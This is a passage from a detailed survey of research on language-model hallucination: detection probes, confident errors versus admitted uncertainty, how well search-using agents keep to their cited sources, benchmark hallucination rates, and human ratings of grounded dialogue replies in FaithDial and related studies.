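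A probe can't be transferred directly between models, because the numbers in their hidden states have different meanings. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has a separate "observer" model process the finished response and applies the probe to the observer's hidden states, which also works for responses from closed models. The AUROC was 0.894 on RAGTruth, where responses come with source texts, so it measures whether the sources support a response, not whether the response is true. Some of that score comes from hallucinations being more common on some tasks than others, and the average AUROC within tasks was 0.859.

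Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a probe on a model that only reads the question and answer can detect errors about as well as a probe on the model that wrote the answer. On science questions where Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating its errors, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, had 0.813, and one on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874. In this case, at least, the probe on Qwen can't have depended much on information about Qwen's uncertainty that was available only in its hidden states.

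### Confident errors and admitted uncertainty

Most of these methods look for some form of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues question whether that is the right target. They call a wrong answer a hallucination only if the model gives it confidently. They put replies such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe 1913" in a separate class, expressed uncertainty, because a reader who sees one knows to check.

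They then divide the confident errors by asking each question again with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness, but without adding hints. Each question the model originally failed to answer correctly gets one of three labels.

| What happens across all versions of the question | Label |
|---|---|
| At least one gets the right answer | Semantic illusion |
| None gets the right answer, and at least one gets an expression of uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
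| None gets the right answer or an expression of uncertainty | Confabulation |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. Similarly, a model with a semantic illusion has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. A confabulation suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it, so it probably needs an outside source or more training.

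Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean an arbitrary error that can change from one sample to the next, whereas here it means an error that persists when the question is rephrased. An error can fit both definitions, since a model can give a different wrong birthday every time, however the question is worded. Semantic entropy would catch that error, but it would miss a semantic illusion if the model gave the same wrong answer every time to the original wording.

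Kim and colleagues used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, three or four instructions and five sampling settings. They reevaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including SelfCheckGPT, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods were given only the original questions, which came from two collections of short factual ones. These are the results for the seven detectors based on uncertainty:

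| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without an invitation to say "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share the detectors missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| **With an invitation in one of the instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Share the detectors missed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |

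The detectors flagged statements of uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because a detector can seem effective by flagging responses that already contain a warning. The confabulations that remained after the invitation were the hardest to find, and the detectors missed half of them.

The gaps are less certain than they look because the miss rates varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, and the most striking figures come from the two smallest classes, which made up 2% and 4% of the errors.

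The labels are a further complication because they apply to questions, not to single responses. A question is labeled as expressed uncertainty if the model answers "I don't know" to at least one version and gets no version right, so the response that the detector scored could still have been a confident error. The finding may therefore partly mean that detectors work best on questions where the model would admit ignorance if invited to, which would be good news for a developer. Conversely, if the model says "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the question is labeled a semantic illusion, although the original reply contained nothing false.

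The two kinds of confident error differ more clearly in how often they can be corrected. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used hidden states were best at finding confabulations, and those that relied on the model's stated confidence were worst. Only four methods used hidden states, so this ranking is preliminary.

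### How far the rephrasing test can be trusted

The labels depend on how many paraphrases of a question the researchers try. If another paraphrase gets the right answer, a confabulation is relabeled as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't give the right answer however the question is phrased. Kim and colleagues found that labels from about ten paraphrases matched those from all 30 well, with an agreement score of about 0.8.

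Stable labels can still be misleading, because one correct answer might be luck. If a model doesn't know which month someone was born in and picks one at random each time, it has a 58% chance of naming the right month at least once in ten guesses, and a 93% chance in 30. The test would then label the question a semantic illusion, implying knowledge the model doesn't have. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't reveal the answer, but this doesn't rule out guessing. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Guessing would be unlikely to reach those rates on questions with thousands of possible answers, but it might on questions about months or countries. Requiring several correct answers would make the test more convincing.

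The instructions matter even more than the number of paraphrases. Adding one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations from 36% to 4%. Nearly all of the errors that had seemed persistent were on questions where the model would express uncertainty when given the option.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on papers about hallucination. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. In an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The survey is small, and agreement among researchers doesn't settle which definition is best. Still, these findings suggest that many published detection rates mix admitted uncertainty with confident error.

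### During a live conversation

Comparing repeated answers is the hardest method to fit into a conversation. The agent has to generate several extra responses before the check can begin, so the user either waits or sees the first response unchecked. The method may also miss errors that build up over several turns. If an agent has already called the fictional Chen Li a professor of bioengineering, every new sample is generated from a conversation containing that claim, so the samples are likely to agree with it and with one another.

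Small talk is another problem for semantic entropy. An agent asked repeatedly what it thinks of a film could give ten different opinions, and the entropy would be high even though there is no fact to get wrong. Nearly all the tests above use factual questions with short answers.

HALT is fast enough to run after each turn, but the standard version needs the complete response because it processes the text in both directions. A forward-only version could in principle run while the agent is still writing, but it scored 0.600, compared with 0.670 for the standard version. Shapiro and colleagues leave detection during generation to future work.

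Probes are the most promising method because a hidden state is available as soon as the model has processed a token. A developer with access to the model could stop a doubtful sentence before the user sees it, or start a search. For a closed model, an observer has to process the text separately, which adds a short delay. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses an observer to label individual tokens, which could let an interface highlight the doubtful words.

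False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. In one of that paper's test sets, answers by Mistral 7B to questions about supplied texts, only 5.6% of the tokens were hallucinated. If a detector caught 80% of those tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, which would be a good result by the standards of these studies, only about a third of the tokens it flagged would be hallucinated. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more errors. A probe also gives only a score, so neither the agent nor the user learns the right answer from it.

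## How can an agent be kept to its sources, and how often does it still stray?

An agent can search for a source before it answers and check its draft against that source afterwards. This prevents many errors, but far from all. On deliberately hard questions, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

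### From a question to a cited answer

Training on FaithDial's rewritten replies or with CTRL's control tokens can make a model stay closer to a passage, but someone still has to supply the right passage, whereas an agent with a search tool finds its own. Suppose a user has been chatting with an agent about the harbour museum and then asks, "Is it still free on Sundays?" A careful agent would go through seven steps.

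1. Write a search query. The agent takes the museum's name from an earlier turn and searches for its Sunday admission price. If it picks the wrong museum, every later step can go perfectly and the answer will still be wrong.
2. Retrieve. A search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The museum's new price list may rank below the old leaflet, or not appear at all.
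3. Read. The agent opens the promising pages. It may skip this step and rely on the snippets, or the page may be a PDF that it can't open.
4. Draft. The model writes an answer with the text of the pages in its prompt. It can still fall back on what it learned in training, or add a rooftop café.
5. Check. A detector splits the draft into claims and compares each one with the pages. It will miss some unsupported claims and flag some supported ones, and it won't notice that a page is out of date.
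6. Rewrite or abstain. The agent corrects or deletes the claims that failed, or admits that it couldn't find the answer. A rewrite can introduce new errors, so it needs checking too.
7. Cite. The agent links each claim to the page that supports it. It may choose the wrong page, or one that has since gone offline.

WikiChat, a research chatbot from 2023, also drafts an answer from memory and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports. Checking every claim adds cost and delay, so some developers may skip the fifth and sixth steps.

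How much those two steps achieve depends on the detector. Suppose 30% of the claims in a draft are unsupported, and the agent deletes every claim that the detector flags. If the detector catches a share $r$ of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the supported ones, the unsupported share of the final answer is

$$\frac{0.3\,(1-r)}{0.3\,(1-r) + 0.7\,(1-f)}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, the unsupported share is 8.7%, but the agent also deletes a tenth of its supported claims. HalluJudge, which missed about four in five natural errors on HalluDial, would reduce the share only from 30% to about 26%.

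### A test with hard questions

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to measure how often models still stray when the questions are difficult and the conversation continues. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. The research questions come from abstracts of scientific papers, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half very well known (over 1,000). One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol for keeping computers in sync.

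After the model's first answer, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, which gives the judge something to look up even when the model answers from memory.

The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, takes claims from the response and searches for the cited work in up to five rounds. It can open web pages and PDFs in full, and it keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. It then gives two verdicts. The reference verdict covers whether the cited work exists and its citation details are correct, and the content verdict covers whether the work supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

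Fan and colleagues give an example of a model writing that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but SimpleQA's creators required answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper was real would have missed the mistake.

The standard is strict. In the instructions for legal claims, a wrong year is enough to fail a reference, and a two-part claim fails if the source supports only one part. A hallucination rate of 84% therefore doesn't mean that the model made up 84% of its claims from nothing.

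The judge checks coding responses differently because code rarely comes with citations. The judge reads the whole response and fails it if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function. For example, a response fails if it calls `read_jsonl` from pandas, a popular Python library that has no such function.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge agreed with their joint labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, agreed with them on 94.0% of references and 81.8% of content.

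The judge is clearly good at telling whether a reference is real. Its 87.9% agreement with the students is harder to interpret, because most models without search failed on more than 80% of the claims in this field. If the ten responses were typical, a judge that marked every claim as failed would have agreed with the students nearly as often. Ten responses in one field is also a small sample, so differences of a few points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

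### What search improved and what it didn't

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The figures below are hallucination rates in percent.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
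| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The average mixes two units, because the coding figures are shares of responses and the others are shares of claims. On claims alone, the figure for Opus 4.5 fell from 71.5% to 30.6%.

Nearly all of that improvement came from research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

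Search also prevented one kind of error much better than the other. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference that doesn't support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
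| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's wrong references, but the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them hardly changed. Users are least likely to notice these errors, because the link works and the title looks relevant.

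Part of the reason may be that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are mainly available as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while the Claude models cited more encyclopedic pages. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage could therefore come from citing pages it could read, which is a reasonable strategy.

Extra reasoning helped less reliably than search did. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but it was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting.

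In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. If so, an agent most needs to search when asked about something that appears only rarely in its training data.

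These rates don't measure how often an assistant goes wrong in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and newer models have superseded all the ones they tested. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. Current models would probably do better still.

### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this happens because the model reads its own earlier mistakes and builds on them. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations came back in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%), and the other models they checked repeated between 4% and 13%.

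Errors do recur, but for most models there are too few repeated references to explain much of a rise. An early mistake could also lead to later ones even if the model doesn't repeat the same reference. Or users may ask for more detail in follow-up questions, and details are harder to get right. The coding conversations suggest that the type of question matters, because the rate fell in later turns as users moved from broad requests to fixing a single function. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up questions.

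In the meantime, a developer has good reason to check each reply before adding it to the conversation, because a reference that the agent removes in the first turn can't mislead it in the third.

### Answers from search snippets

An agent can also search and then fail to use what it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026, such as which club an athlete plays for or what a drug's label warns about. A model that searches and still gives the old value has made this mistake.

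In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, got 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. It still got 93.5% of plain questions right, not counting abstentions, so search snippets are often enough to answer correctly.

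Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six versions of open models the same ten search results for each fact, along with tools for opening pages. The share of cases in which a model opened no pages ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share dropped to 9.9%, which suggests that how much a model reads depends on the search tool as well as the model. The table combines the results for all seven models.

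| What the model did | Gave the outdated answer | Cited a page that contradicted its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

This is only a correlation. The small model Qwen3-8B read the least and had the most contradictory citations, so some of the gap reflects differences between models that read more and models that read less.

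A more direct test used 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the evidence in the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the athlete's Wikipedia page was already in the prompt, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the number accepted fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. A developer could therefore prevent many of these errors by automatically putting whole pages in the prompt, though this would make the prompt longer.

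Snippets are especially likely to mislead a model about sports transfers. The new club appeared in the snippets for 72% of the athletes and the old club for 70%, so the model often had to choose between them. For drug labels, the new text appeared in a snippet for only 8% of the facts, so a model that didn't open the label could hardly have found it.

Qwen3-8B's remaining errors show that having the page in the prompt isn't always enough. Walters and colleagues translated the model's hidden states at each layer into scores for words, which show roughly which answer the model favors at that point. Their prompts stated that an athlete played for the old club and included a Wikipedia page with the new one. When Qwen3-8B got the answer wrong, the new club scored higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. In Gemma's errors, the old club scored higher throughout.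 The researchers didn't change the hidden states to see what would happen, so these measurements describe the failure but don't establish its cause.

In a related task, the model had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures. Without this repetition, the model may lose track of the question because it comes before everything the model retrieves.

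With OpenAI's search tool, only 2.6% of Luna's answers had a citation that contradicted them, compared with HalluHard's rates of around 30%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Walters and colleagues count a citation as a failure only if the page contradicts the answer, whereas Fan and colleagues also fail a claim when the source doesn't mention it. Luna's answers are also much shorter, with fewer details to get wrong. Luna's rate could be higher in normal use, because most of the prompts required a fixed answer line. In a test without search, adding that line made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to accept false claims.

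When the models gave an outdated answer, checking the link usually revealed this. On questions that asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and only 6 of 694 current ones.

### Citations in 112,000 responses

The largest study of these failures is *Verified Misguidance*, by Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They asked ten models from five companies, all with search, 11,200 questions posted on 28 Stack Exchange communities, which cover subjects such as medicine, law, programming and home repair. The models gave 112,000 responses with about 1.27 million citations. After downloading the cited pages, the researchers could evaluate 761,495 of these citations.

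GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, judged each citation in three ways:

- Whether the page supports the text that cites it. 30.6% of citations failed, and for most of those the page supported none of the cited text.
- Whether that type of site is suitable for the subject. A personal blog is acceptable for a recipe but not for medical advice. 27.1% failed.
- Whether the page's purpose fits the question. An advertisement, for example, is a poor source for a factual question. 5.1% failed.

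Models whose citations usually supported the text often cited unsuitable sources. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, only 12.3% of citations failed to support the text, but 30.1% were unsuitable. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. It took 41.8% of its citations from official sites and only 8.0% were unsuitable, but 42.3% failed to support the text.

Answers can look equally good but differ greatly in how well their sources support them. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. The Anthropic models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations supported the text. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations did not support it.

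The comparison between companies may not be entirely fair, because only Anthropic and Google return the cited passage in a structured form. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues had to use a window of two sentences around each citation marker. That window can include a statement that rests on another source, or on none, which the judge could then count against the citation. Seo and colleagues call the wide window conservative because it won't miss the cited claim, but it could make the failure rate too high.

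They also describe all their failure rates as lower limits, because they couldn't download 36.8% of the citations, mostly from forums, blogs and social media. This makes sense for suitability, since such sites fail that test more often, but it doesn't follow for support, because a forum post can back up a sentence as well as any other page. The judge agreed fairly well with human labels on 200 examples, with an agreement score of 0.858.

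Long answers give a user many chances to come across a bad citation. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses had at least one citation that failed in one of the three ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 13.1% of its citations failed on support. If these failures were independent, about 83% of its responses would contain at least one such failure, but only 62.9% did. Failures probably cluster in certain responses, although variation in the number of citations per response would also lower the figure.

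Some of the failures are dead links, which have little to do with the model's writing. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or couldn't be reached. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, at a web address that had shut down months earlier. An agent could catch these links by opening each one before it shows the answer.

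Reasoning had mixed effects here too. Perplexity's reasoning model gave half as many citations as its standard model, and its failure rate on support was 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for the standard model. Reasoning made almost no difference between xAI's two models. For both companies, it had little effect on whether the sources were suitable, perhaps because the search engine determined which pages the model could choose from.

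### Rates for the newest models

The studies above don't cover the strongest models of December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* does, but it tests whether a model can recall facts, not whether it keeps to a source. If $N$ is the number of questions, $C$ the number of correct answers and $I$ the number of incorrect ones, its three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,\frac{C-I}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{N-C}.$$

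The hallucination rate is therefore calculated only from the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not from all questions. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of giving a partial one or admitting that it didn't know.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which together imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer, must be near 57%.

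Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model that small can't know very much, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions. A low rate on this test is a sign of caution and doesn't mean that a model knows a lot.

When Artificial Analysis introduced this version in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Comparing the new scores with older ones would make the models seem to have got worse.

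FACTS, a benchmark from Google, has separate parts for keeping to a supplied document, answering from memory and answering with search. (A fourth part uses images.) Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores from its launch, for models that are now about a year old:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
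| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

GPT-5 scored about 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro when answering from memory, but the two were level when they had to keep to a document. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model more faithful to a source. Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable because the questions and grading differ.

The company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries add things that aren't in the original document. It has also replaced its test documents with a larger and harder set, because the old one "has served its purpose". As with AA-Omniscience, scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

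Artificial Analysis checks whether agents' work is supported by sources in a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1. Judges compare each document an agent writes with the task's source documents, and a single serious hallucination means no credit, even if the agent has met every other requirement. The score reflects both legal skill and faithfulness to the sources, so an agent can score low without making anything up.

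## Do people rate grounded responses as clearer, more cooperative and more engaging?

In several studies, people rated agents with better-grounded replies as more cooperative and engaging, mainly when work had also gone into making the replies sound conversational. Models that stayed close to their source by copying it usually got lower ratings. There is little evidence on whether people find grounded replies clearer.

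The most detailed ratings come from FaithDial, for which Dziri and colleagues paid workers to correct the wizard's replies in Wizard of Wikipedia.

### How workers rewrote the replies

Ten workers edited the replies after passing a 20-question test and a trial round. They first decided whether the Wikipedia snippet supported each reply, then replaced anything unsupported with something from the snippet. If the snippet didn't answer the question, the wizard had to admit this and offer a related fact. Workers also added facts to empty replies such as "That's nice", and rewrote supported replies that ignored the other person. They had to paraphrase the snippet, and an automatic check caught copied text.

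Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the seeker's messages, because some no longer made sense after the edits. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful.

The workers changed the style of the conversations as well as the facts. In the original collection, 98.9% of the faithful replies only gave information. In the new one, 35.5% of faithful replies included a follow-up question, 36.2% included an opinion that the source supported, and 18.3% acknowledged what the other person had said. For example, one snippet defined homebrewing as making beer on a small scale for personal use, and the new wizard replied, "Interesting that you've done homebrewing before. So you just brew enough for yourself?"

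A model trained on these replies will therefore learn conversational habits as well as faithfulness. This makes the ratings hard to interpret, because raters may have been responding to either.

### Training with faithful and unfaithful replies

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5 on the original replies and on the corrected ones. They also tried three additions, including CTRL's control tokens, which steer a model towards its source, and loss truncation. Loss truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, since many of them may be unfaithful.

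The third was a contrastive objective called InfoNCE, which trains the model to tell a faithful reply from unfaithful ones. It adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^{\top}x^{+})}{\sum_{x'}\exp(c^{\top}x')}$$

Here $c$ is a list of numbers representing the conversation and the source, and $x^{+}$ represents the faithful reply. The product $c^{\top}x$ is the model's score for a reply. The sum covers the faithful reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. With eight unfaithful replies, the loss is $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, if all nine scores are equal. It falls to about 0.34 if the faithful reply scores 3 points more than each of the others.

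Some of the unfaithful replies were original replies that the workers had labelled as hallucinated. To get more, the researchers swapped verbs or names in the snippet and gave the altered version to a model trained on the original conversations. For example, "opened in 1931" in the museum leaflet might become "closed in 1931", and the model would write a reply to match.

### What the raters judged

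Three raters judged each of 1,600 replies, 200 from each of eight models. They followed the two steps of AIS, judging whether a reply was interpretable and then whether the source supported it. They labelled unfaithful replies as hallucinated or generic. Only faithful replies received scores from 1 to 4 on three further scales:

- **Cooperative:** the reply fits the previous turn and doesn't mislead or act unhelpfully.
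- **Engaging:** it prompts further replies and moves the conversation forward.
- **Abstractive:** it uses information from the source in a new way.

Agreement between raters was high, at 0.75 or above on every quality.

These definitions are narrower than the everyday words. A reply is interpretable if a reader can understand it without the source, so a wordy or badly organised reply can pass. A reply scores well as "engaging" if it invites an answer, which it can easily do by ending on a question, even if the other person is bored. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), the raters, who were researchers from the lab that ran the study, instead judged whether they themselves were engaged and wanted to continue. The same reply could score well on one definition of engaging and badly on the other.

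These are the FaithDial results:

| T5 trained on | Interpretable | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Engaging | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 93.2% | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Original, with CTRL | 95.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 94.3% | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Corrected replies | 94.4% | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Original, then corrected | 95.2% | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 | 2.44 |
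| Corrected, with CTRL | 96.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Corrected, with loss truncation | 94.2% | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 | 2.42 |
| Corrected, with InfoNCE | 97.2% | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 | 2.92 |

Training plain T5 on the corrected replies raised its cooperativeness score by 0.66 points and its engagement score by 0.61. The InfoNCE model scored best on every measure, though its leads over plain T5 on cooperativeness and engagement weren't statistically significant. Raters found most of these models cooperative but not very engaging, and only the InfoNCE model scored above 2.5, the middle of the scale, for engagement.

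Dziri and colleagues' results for clarity are much weaker than their paper's summary suggests. They report that training on FaithDial made replies more interpretable, but for plain T5 the share of interpretable replies rose from 93.2% to 94.4%, a difference of two or three replies in 200. They mark no differences in interpretability as significant. Raters could understand nearly all the replies from every model, which left little room for improvement.

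The mean abstractiveness in the table is 0.92, which is impossible on a scale with a stated minimum of 1. The number could be a misprint, or raters may have been able to give zeros. Neither would reverse the main comparison, but if the scale started at zero, its midpoint would also be lower.

Dziri and colleagues also tested two of the models on 200 questions that couldn't be answered from the source. Three annotators judged that the InfoNCE model trained on corrected replies handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for the loss-truncation model trained on the originals. When asked whether it had considered being a paramedic, the loss-truncation model responded as if it were a nurse who found hospital work tiring. The InfoNCE model responded that it was a bot and couldn't be a paramedic, then explained what paramedics do.

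This is a large improvement, but the two models differed in both training data and method. The workers had also written many replies of this kind. In a sample of 45 corrected conversations, about half contained a question whose answer wasn't in the source.

### Were the replies better because they were grounded?

Raters scored cooperativeness and engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the ratings don't compare grounded replies with ungrounded ones. An unfaithful reply such as "I absolutely love to surf" would have received no engagement score. The scores cover roughly 70 to 80 of the 200 replies from T5 trained on the original replies, and about 140 from T5 trained on the corrected ones.

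This matters because the missing replies may have been the chattiest. Suppose raters had also scored the hallucinated replies and given them an average engagement score of $e$, the same for both models. Leaving out the few generic and uninterpretable replies, the two models would have had equal overall scores if

$$0.39 \times 1.72 + 0.61\,e = 0.75 \times 2.33 + 0.25\,e,$$

which gives $e \approx 3.0$. That is higher than any model's score for its faithful replies, but not out of the question for personal stories and jokes. The higher engagement score therefore depends partly on something nobody measured.

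The same calculation for cooperativeness gives 4.3, which is above the top of the scale. So on this assumption, the model trained on corrected replies would still have come out as more cooperative, no matter how raters scored the hallucinations.

The CTRL results suggest that grounding alone doesn't make replies cooperative. Adding CTRL to T5 trained on the original replies cut hallucinations by 11.6 percentage points, but cooperativeness fell by one point and engagement by 0.39. With T5 trained on the corrected replies, CTRL again lowered cooperativeness by about a point. Both the corrected data and CTRL made T5 more faithful, but only the corrected data made it better at conversation, most likely because the workers had rewritten the replies in a conversational style.

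The raters also read single replies from conversations they hadn't taken part in, and they had the source to check. A real user usually has a reason for asking and can't see the source.

### Ratings on other conversations

On each of three collections, Dziri and colleagues then compared T5 trained on FaithDial with T5 trained on that collection's own replies. Three workers judged 200 replies from each model.

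| Test conversations | Training replies | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Topical-Chat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.78 |

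On Topical-Chat, the FaithDial model hallucinated much less, but raters found it less cooperative and engaging. In one conversation, someone mentioned that a University of Iowa locker room is painted pink and wondered why. The Topical-Chat model replied with a joke that the visiting team was probably scared of it, which the source didn't support. The FaithDial model replied that it didn't know, then changed the subject to the highest score in football. This reply was faithful, but a rater might find it less engaging.

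Dziri and colleagues report contradictory results for CMU-DoG. They write that the FaithDial model was less engaging on both Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG, but in their table its engagement score on CMU-DoG is higher (2.14 compared with 1.57), with the difference marked as significant. The sentence is probably wrong, since it covers four comparisons and is right about the other three, but the two numbers could also have been swapped in the table.

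Familiarity with the conversational style could explain part of this pattern. The FaithDial model learned from conversations in which one person asks and the other informs, which gave it an advantage on Wizard of Wikipedia. Topical-Chat's workers had no such roles. The higher scores on Wizard of Wikipedia and the lower scores on Topical-Chat may therefore come from how familiar the style was rather than from grounding.

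### Giving a model the source without rewriting its style

A simpler way to study the effect of a source is to train the same model with and without one. Nakamura, Levy and colleagues (2022) did this in *HYBRIDIALOGUE*, using 4,844 conversations about Wikipedia tables and text. They fine-tuned DialoGPT, a small dialogue model with 124 million parameters, to answer questions either from the conversation alone or from the conversation and the relevant references. Two crowdworkers rated replies from each version on 200 test examples, from 1 to 5.

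| Quality | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (fits the question and the conversation) | 3.88 | 3.59 |
| Fluency (proper English) | 3.98 | 3.68 |
| Informativeness (matches the human-written answer) | 3.13 | 3.49 |

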